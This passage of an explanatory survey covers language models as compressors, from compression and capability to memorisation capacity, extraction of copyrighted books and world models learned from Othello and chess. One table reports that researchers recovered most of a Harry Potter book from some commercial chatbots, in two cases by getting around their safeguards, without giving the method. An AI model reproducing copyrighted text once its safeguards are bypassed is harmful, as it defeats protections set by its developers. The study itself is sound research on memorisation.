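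The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it looks because random shuffling adds entropy to the text, so even a perfect predictor would have a higher loss on it. The reversals and the counting rules are fairer tests because they can be undone exactly, which leaves the text's total entropy unchanged. If a model does worse on these versions, something about the model must favour the original order.

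Later studies extended the method beyond English, with conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 models on 12 languages and found that the models mostly did better on a real language than on its impossible counterpart. But they also did better on some impossible languages than on real languages other than the counterpart. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used a wider set of languages and alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and the altered one equally easily.

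Chomsky's claim is too strong as stated, because the models do learn some word orders more easily than others. The differences are small and depend on the language and how it is altered. One possible reason is that transformers use nearby information more easily than distant information, which would help with most human languages and many other kinds of sequence. Together with the results on photographs and speech, this suggests that large models fit human language closely mostly because of their training data and only slightly because of the network's design.

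### Does better compression go with greater ability?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared about 30 open models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematical reasoning. For each area, they measured how many bits per character the models needed to compress related text, using newly collected text to avoid any the models had been trained on. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. Mazor and colleagues cite this result as support for the long-standing idea that intelligence is closely related to compression.

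A correlation this high makes compression a good predictor of benchmark scores among models of that generation, but it doesn't show that compression produces the ability. Training larger models on more data lowers the loss and raises the scores, so compression and scores would improve together even if each depended on something else that comes with scale.

The question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists these losses, also called log-perplexities, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large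 body of data. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation group METR. All the losses were measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

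Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart and OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time. He concludes that nearly all of the progress came from training after the base model. The loss measurements may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a loss calculated per token, and because the test text was fairly small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

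Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve and objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but objects mainly that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, includes Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on an index of general capability.

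| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. These models have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

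Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit. Developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they arrange the training or format the test, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their values.

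These figures are consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings. Lower loss will go with greater ability when models differ mostly in how well they learned to predict text, but loss can't be used to distinguish models that have similar base models and different later training. Pachocki concedes part of this, noting in the post that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

### What good prediction requires

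*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the best-known argument for why prediction should lead to ability, which comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. People write about the world, so Sutskever calls what they write a "projection of the world onto text". He argues that to predict text very well, a network has to learn the rules of whatever the text describes. His example is a detective story that ends just as the detective is about to name the murderer. Predicting the name reliably depends on working out who lied, who had a motive and who could have been in the room, rather than guessing "the butler" because butlers are often guilty in such stories.

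The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect, and the murderer's name accounts for very little of the loss. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. Solving the crime saves three bits when the detective names the murderer, or 0.00003 bits per token averaged over the novel. Small improvements in spelling, grammar and style could lower the loss by much more. We would therefore expect models to develop this kind of understanding late, if at all. Scheibner and colleagues' finding that a model learns to use distant text slowly is consistent with this, although it concerns distant text in general, not solving mysteries.

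Queloz and Beckmann raise a different objection. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by writing them in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws advanced astronomy.

Sutskever could reply that his argument concerns very good compression, and shorthand is poor compression. Shorthand makes each entry shorter but doesn't help predict where Mars will be next month, whereas Kepler's laws make most future entries unnecessary. This reply answers the stenographer example, but it works less well against an astronomer who keeps adding circles upon circles to the planets' orbits until the positions come out right. With enough circles, this astronomer can predict very accurately without having found Kepler's laws. A two-part code would penalise the long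 list of circles, but next-token training doesn't directly penalise the complexity of what a network has learned.

Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts relate. Because such a model can predict information that would otherwise have to be stored separately, they see compression as a sign of understanding, but not as the same thing. They think human understanding so often takes the form of a few short principles because people have to show others that they know what they are doing, and teachers have limited time to pass on what they know. A network that learns only to predict faces neither pressure, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. If they are right, a model's success at compression gives us no reason to expect that a person could read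 what it has learned.

Some evidence suggests that models and people group concepts differently. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with data from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people sorted items into categories such as birds and furniture and rated how typical each item was, with a robin, for example, judged a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' representations of the same words formed groups that broadly matched the human categories, but they matched the typicality ratings much less well. On a measure that weighs compactness against lost detail, the models' groups were more efficient than people's. Shani and colleagues conclude that models lean towards statistical compression, while people keep distinctions that are useful in other ways. But the measure rewards compactness, and a concept that scores as inefficient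 may still serve a person well. The comparison also covers only single words, which are a small part of how people and models use concepts.

### How reinforcement learning changes the target

All of the estimates of entropy above describe how closely a model approximates text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning gives the model a different target. In a common version, the model earns a reward for each answer and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The best possible result has a simple form:

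new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose only one in ten people who answer a question online get it right, and the base model has learned this proportion exactly. Training gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β set to 0.2. This multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148, and raises its probability from 10% to 94%.

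The model is now much more useful but compresses what people write much less well. If we count all the wrong answers as one outcome, its loss on human answers to this question rises from 0.47 bits, the lowest possible, to about 3.7 bits. A smaller β moves the model further from human text, and without the penalty nothing in the objective keeps it close.

Kipf and colleagues compress text with base models because, they note, tuning a model for chat distorts the token probabilities that the compressor relies on. Similarly, a base model's low loss is evidence about how well that model approximates human language use. This evidence doesn't extend to a chatbot tuned from it, because the chatbot's probabilities describe what the chatbot would write.

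Text written by a language model can resemble human writing in its overall statistics. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the entropy of long passages by GPT-5 and of English books from Project Gutenberg. The method counts which letters follow which strings of letters and merges strings that have similar continuations, without using a language model. GPT-5's prose had an entropy of 0.74 bits per character, and the human prose 0.77. The two are about equally predictable, but this is weak evidence that they are alike in other ways. Replacing the letters in the human books using a fixed one-to-one cipher would make them unreadable without changing their entropy.

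## How much of the training text the weights keep

Low loss on new text shows that a model has learned regularities of the language, but it does not show how much of the training text the weights hold. Two of the best-known criticisms of language models depend partly on that amount.

### The blurry JPEG and the stochastic parrot

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compares language models with a Xerox photocopier that changed the numbers on a floor plan. In 2013, workers at a German construction company noticed that the copy gave the area of all three rooms as 14.13 square metres, while the original gave 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42. To save space, the machine kept a single copy of regions that looked alike, and it had stored one label for all three rooms.

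Chiang imagines someone who has to fit the whole web onto a server with one per cent of the necessary space. Lossless compression can't do this, but a lossy program that keeps only statistical regularities might. The server's owner could then get the gist of a page but would never find an exact quotation, "because the words aren't what's being stored". On this view, a chatbot's false statements are like the wrong room sizes a photocopier printed on a floor plan, plausible replacements for details that the compression discarded. Chiang adds that the lack of exact quotation makes the model look cleverer, because we tend to think that students who use their own words have understood the material.

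The essay also contains an argument for the opposite view. The best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic examples is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could also solve problems that were never in the file. Chiang argued that GPT-3 had not worked out the rules, since it got almost all two-digit sums right but only 10% of five-digit sums, apparently because it failed to carry the 1. That failure is weak evidence about the models of 2026, some of which produce new results in mathematics. The calculator example still applies to them, because it shows that a compressed copy of a text can consist largely of a procedure.

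Chiang also said he would drop the analogy if models began to produce text good enough to train new models, since repeatedly resaving a JPEG only degrades it. Developers now routinely train on model output, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Apertus 1.5. The automatic check used there adds information, which resaving a JPEG does not, so this training meets Chiang's condition only for answers that a program can check.

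*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the other criticism. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview about the metaphor, Bender says the model parrots things back "but not verbatim".

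Their main claim is about meaning. People who talk to each other have intentions and some shared knowledge of the situation, while the training data contains only the words. No measurement of storage can settle that dispute, but such measurements can test the idea that models mostly recombine stored text. (Guest and colleagues go further and compare neural networks to databases.)

### Counting bits with random strings

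If a model correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", it may have memorised the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which knows the language in general but has not specifically learned this text. Suppose the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 30. The trained model then holds 70 bits of information about that particular passage, which they call unintended memorisation. In general,

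memorised bits = code length with the reference model − code length with the better of the two models.

For real text, the measured amount of memorisation depends on the choice of reference model, since a better one leaves less to count as memorised. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by using random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits, and no knowledge of language or anything else can shorten it. If a trained model encodes one of these strings in 4 bits, the other 700 must have come from its weights.

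Morris and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 design, from about 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Across the models, the limit averaged about 3.5 bits per weight, though the researchers usually give the figure as 3.6. Each weight took up 16 bits of memory. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not add storage capacity.

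The number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to another family of small transformers, using random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and measured 2 bits per weight on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data. The figure of 3.6 is therefore better treated as "a few bits per weight", especially for models hundreds of times larger than those Morris and colleagues tested with random strings.

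### Counting facts

A model can store a fact without storing its wording. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people to count only the facts stored. They drew each person's details at random from fixed lists, so a model could not work out someone's birthday from their university or employer.

| Detail | Number of possibilities | Bits |
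|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Main subject of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

This comes to about 48 bits per person, plus a few more for the name. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information.

The researchers wrote the biographies using 50 different sentence templates for each detail. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per weight, so one person's details take up the equivalent of about 24 weights. The models could also learn to answer direct questions about these people, which suggests that they had stored usable facts and not just sentences.

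Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words. Storing the exact text would take about 100 billion bits, assuming six characters per word and 0.85 bits per character, the rate at which LLaMA-7B encoded a newly released book. If their estimate of the knowledge is right, the facts need only about a seventh of the space that the wording does. That estimate is a rough guess, because nobody has counted the facts in Wikipedia. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic calculation by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in the Wikidata database in 100 passes through the data.

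The models reached 2 bits per weight only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight. When useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without it. Most of this loss disappeared when the researchers marked the start of each useful text, much as a website's name might identify a reliable source. Real models train on a mixture of good and bad text in which many facts appear only a few times, so they probably store much less than their capacity would allow.

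### Eight billion weights and fifteen trillion tokens

These rates let us compare a model's capacity with the size of its training data. A model with 8 billion weights might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the smaller Apertus model was. *Llamazip* (Dréano, Molloy and Murphy, 2025) gives token counts for a billion bytes of Wikipedia and for a recent online novel. From these counts, we calculate that a Llama 3 token covers about 3.5 bytes of the Wikipedia text and 4.2 bytes of the novel. At those ratios, 15 trillion tokens make up 52 to 62 terabytes of plain text.

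| What is stored | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Training text as plain text | 60 terabytes |
| Training text after good compression (0.85 bits per character) | 6 terabytes |
| The model's weights at 16 bits each | 16 gigabytes |
| What the weights can memorise at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 gigabytes |

Morris and colleagues give 7 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens, which is close to the compressed size but far too small for plain text.

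Even after good compression, the training text is well over a thousand times too large for the weights to hold. This shortfall is larger than the one in Chiang's analogy, where a server has one per cent of the space needed. The weights can therefore keep almost none of the average passage's exact wording.

An average can hide large differences between texts. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so at 0.85 bits per character a model could store it in about 29 kilobytes. The 3.6 gigabytes in the table would hold around 125,000 books of that length if the model used its weights for nothing else. The training text is about as long as 200 million such books, so a model can't keep all of it, but it could keep a few hundred complete novels in less than one per cent of its capacity.

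Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With little data, the models memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. The researchers find it plausible that a model that has reached capacity can reduce its loss further only by sharing information between passages, and that this leads it to learn general patterns.

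Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages about equally often, so these completions didn't depend on having memorised the passage. Nobody could tell from a model's loss alone whether an average passage had been in the training data. Morris and colleagues predict the same for any model with more than about 100 training tokens per weight, and the model in our example has nearly 1,900.

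Their prediction is about an average passage that appears once. Famous books are different, because copies and quotations of them can appear all over the web.

### Books recovered word for word

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. About every ten characters in each book, they took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

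This threshold is very demanding. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to about 10 bits of surprise for all 50 tokens together, while 50 tokens of ordinary prose would have 185 bits at the rate of 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured on stories from Reddit. To pass, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. The researchers got it to write out a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from just the first few words.

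Morris and colleagues object to treating extraction as proof of memorisation, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. If the prompt asks for the word "cat" a thousand times, the answer shows nothing about the training data. The objection holds when the prompt contains most of the information in the output. It doesn't apply to *Harry Potter*. A few opening words can't determine a whole novel, so the rest must have come from the weights.

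Compression is another way to detect memorised books. Dréano and colleagues wrote a program that uses Llama 3 8B to predict a text and records only the tokens that the model's top guess gets wrong, much as Shannon replaced correct guesses with dashes. The program shrank *Alice in Wonderland* 40-fold and *Frankenstein* 27-fold, but it shrank three texts published after the model's release, a fan-fiction novel and two academic books, only about fourfold. Some of the difference could arise because some prose is easier to predict, but even text written by chatbots, which is very predictable, shrank less than sevenfold.

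The models in these experiments have public weights, so researchers can read their probabilities directly. Developers of commercial chatbots reveal less, and they train the chatbots not to reproduce copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four of these chatbots (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied the opening of a book, asked the chatbot to continue it exactly, and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word.

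| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Getting around the model's safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | A plain request |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | A plain request |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Getting around the model's safeguards |

Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two of the books almost completely. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect the refusal more than what its weights contain. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models.

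Chiang's claim that nobody will find an exact quotation is therefore wrong for some famous books, but it is a good description of what happens to most of the training text. Bender's "not verbatim" needs the same exception. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had already warned in 2021 that users could prompt large models to reveal specific training data. Each side in copyright lawsuits tends to ignore half of this evidence. Authors have described models as copying machines, while companies say models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues think both descriptions oversimplify, because the amount of text kept varies by model and by book.

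### How far simple counts go

A model might store very few passages word for word and still do little more than combine fragments of its training text. We can test this by building an N-gram model, which only counts. It finds every place where the last few words occur in a body of text and predicts the word that most often came next. Traditional N-gram models use about five words at most, because longer sequences soon become too rare to count. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows about 2 quadrillion sequences of just three tokens, which is 150 times the number of tokens in a 15-trillion-token text.

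*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed limit. Its program searches trillions of tokens for the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the collection, and counts what followed it. It predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to five tokens. Combining it with large neural models also reduced their perplexity. The counts must contain useful information that the neural models had not kept, as we would expect if their weights have room for only a small part of the text.

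In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen tested how well counts of short token sequences in the training text predict a transformer's output. He used a large set of rules that predict the next token from the last few. Some rules use all of those tokens, such as the last three, while others skip some, such as the middle one. For each text, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule and the transformer had the same top prediction 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

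Much of what these transformers predict looks like local counting, but the agreement rates overstate how well the counting rules work, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. Replacing the transformer with these rules would require knowing in advance which one to use, and Nguyen's method doesn't explain how the transformer would choose. Even with this advantage, the rules missed about a fifth of the top predictions on children's stories and a third on Wikipedia. Matching the top prediction is also easier than matching all the probabilities. In much ordinary text the next token is easy to guess, so two very different methods will often agree on it.

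### Sums and invented names

The capacity measurements can sometimes rule out memorisation. There are 10 billion ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99,999, or 5 billion if we ignore their order. Each answer takes about 17 bits, so a table of those 5 billion answers would take around 85 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store only about 29 billion bits. If such a model reliably adds any two five-digit numbers, it can't be looking up the answers in a table. It must have learned some shorter method, as in Chiang's calculator example, though this calculation doesn't show which one.

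Predictors that look up text in a collection, such as infini-gram, also have trouble with invented names. Consider the text "Threlvok handed Ombrisane the key, so the person who now has the key is". A competent transformer will continue with "Ombrisane". Such a predictor can't find the whole text in its collection, so it looks up a shorter ending, such as "has the key is", and predicts whatever followed it there. If "Ombrisane" never occurs in the collection, this method cannot produce the full name except by accident. The transformer has to take the name from the prompt and choose the person who received the key over the person who gave it away.

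In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on school mathematics problems rewritten with different names and numbers. Changing the names affected the models' accuracy less than changing the numbers did. This suggests that these models had a fairly general way of handling names but relied more on familiar examples for the arithmetic.

A defender of the parrot metaphor could reply that the model has stored a pattern with gaps, such as "A handed B the key, so B has the key", and fills the gaps from the prompt. That may well be right, but a pattern that works for any pair of names is a rule, and the network needs some way to recognise which word fills which gap and to carry that word to the end of the text. Bender and colleagues could accept this and still maintain that the model attaches no meaning to "key". Their further claim, that a language model's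 text is not based on any model of the world, is easier to test on networks trained on games, where researchers know the exact state of the board at every move.

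## Experiments on models trained on games and simulated processes

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on written records of chess games to measure how well they track the state of the world a text describes. Other researchers have since used Othello, taxi routes, planetary orbits and random processes. They generate or collect sequences from a source they understand and train a transformer from scratch to predict the next token, without giving it other information such as a game's board or rules. They then look for a representation of the source inside the network.

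### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for a representation of a chessboard, they run the network on thousands of games, record its activations after each move, and train the probe to predict the piece on each square. The network's weights stay fixed. If the probe also works on new games, the activations must contain information about the board.

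A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it finds properties that correspond to directions. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can do some of the calculation itself. Even an untrained network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so researchers also train probes on one for comparison.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. If a network adds up prices, a probe might detect from its activations whether the first price was even, although the network doesn't need that information to compute the total. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to edit the activations, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California.

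### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record is a list of up to 60 squares, such as F4, and does not include the discs' colours. A disc can change colour several times, so working out which moves are legal usually requires knowing the effects of many earlier moves.

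In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was just 0.02%, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

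The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones. Predictions made without the edit averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards can't have appeared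 in Othello-GPT's training data, so this is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from a representation of the board.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the black-and-white probes. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a network that uses this encoding has no fixed direction for "black". Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which left 0.10 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven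 language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### How the network works out the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board, then using it to find legal moves. This description outlines the method but does not explain how the network calculates each step.

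Othello-GPT can't follow a whole game as a person would, by updating the board after every move, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have calculated. If the board after move 20 is complete in layer five, the calculation for move 21 can't use it until layer six. With only eight layers, the network soon runs out of layers for further updates.

The Othello model seems to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. The neuron applies the rule only in this part of the board, so the network needs other neurons for the rest. Some neurons detect arrangements of discs that make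 a particular move legal. Neurons in three layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly.

The network might also contain a compact general method that nobody has found, but the evidence so far favours a large collection of local rules. The two-step account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. It may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods.

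A network can therefore represent the board accurately and still be hard to read. We can label its representation of every square and predict the effect of an edit. But a program that reproduced the network's own method would need a long list of rules, many specific to one corner of the board, whereas a programmer could write the rules of Othello in a few dozen lines.

### Chess games between people

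Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from Othello championships, and it did worse than the one trained on random games. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. This raised the possibility that networks learn the board well only from random games.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship collection was too small, and trained transformers on 16 million chess games that people had played online. The larger of the two models had 50 million weights and read the games one character at a time. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, the moves in every game had stopped matching any game in the training data by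 the tenth turn.

Linear probes identified the contents of squares on the chessboard with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the model's internal representation of the board to delete a piece that the model was about to move. Before the edit, only about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it often moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. Deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the model's representation.

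The model also represented the players' skill, which never appears on the board. A linear probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% for an untrained network. Karvonen calculated a direction for skill and added it to the activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against Stockfish from 17% to 43%. A likely explanation is that the random moves resembled weak play, so the model predicted more weak moves. In games from the normal starting position, the gain was only about three percentage points. A model trained to imitate people's moves can therefore be capable of playing better than it usually does.

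### Keeping track of probabilities

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but text usually leaves some uncertainty about its source. For example, a chess model can only estimate how good the players are from their moves. The simplest sources that leave such uncertainty are hidden Markov models, which are always in one of several hidden states. At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities that depend on its current state.

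For example, suppose someone has two coins. Coin A lands heads three times in four, and coin B one time in four. The person flips a coin, announces the result, and then swaps to the other coin with a probability of 1/5. A listener who wants to predict the flips has to estimate which coin is in use. At the start, each coin has a probability of 0.5. If the first flip is heads, we multiply each probability by that coin's chance of heads:

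- Coin A: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375
- Coin B: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

These add up to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives a probability of 0.75 that the coin just flipped was A. After allowing for a swap, the probability that the next flip uses coin A is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The probability of heads on the next flip is then 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575. If that flip is tails, the same calculation lowers the probability of coin A to about 0.43. If the tails had come first and the heads second, the probability of coin A would be 0.57. An ideal predictor therefore needs this probability, called its belief state, or equivalent information, because counts of heads and tails leave out their order.

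With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process with three hidden states and three tokens whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside this triangle. They trained a small transformer on sequences from the process and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional residual stream. In one plane, the activations formed the same fractal. The pattern also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not created the fractal.

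In this process, the next-token probabilities are closely related to the beliefs, so the fractal could have reflected only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Different beliefs about this process often give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer represented information needed for later predictions, although its training scored only its predictions of the next token. The researchers could find this information only by combining the activations from all layers.

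These were probing experiments without interventions, so they don't establish how the transformers update their beliefs or whether they use the directions the regression found. Shai and colleagues also point to a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require linear representations, so they must result from how networks learn.

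The number of possible hidden states grows very quickly, which is a larger problem for applying this to language. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a general belief about them takes 242 numbers. If the processes are independent, two numbers for each are enough, or ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on combinations of five independent processes of this kind. They gave each combination of outputs a single token, so the tokens did not reveal the separate processes. The activations settled into about ten dimensions, with a separate set of directions for each process, even though the network had room for all 242. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, the networks still learned the separate version first, although it was less accurate. This makes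 it more plausible that a network could track many properties of a text at once, as long as the properties are mostly independent.

### Street maps that don't fit together

A network can predict almost perfectly while knowing almost nothing about the process that generated its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

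They therefore proposed two stricter tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

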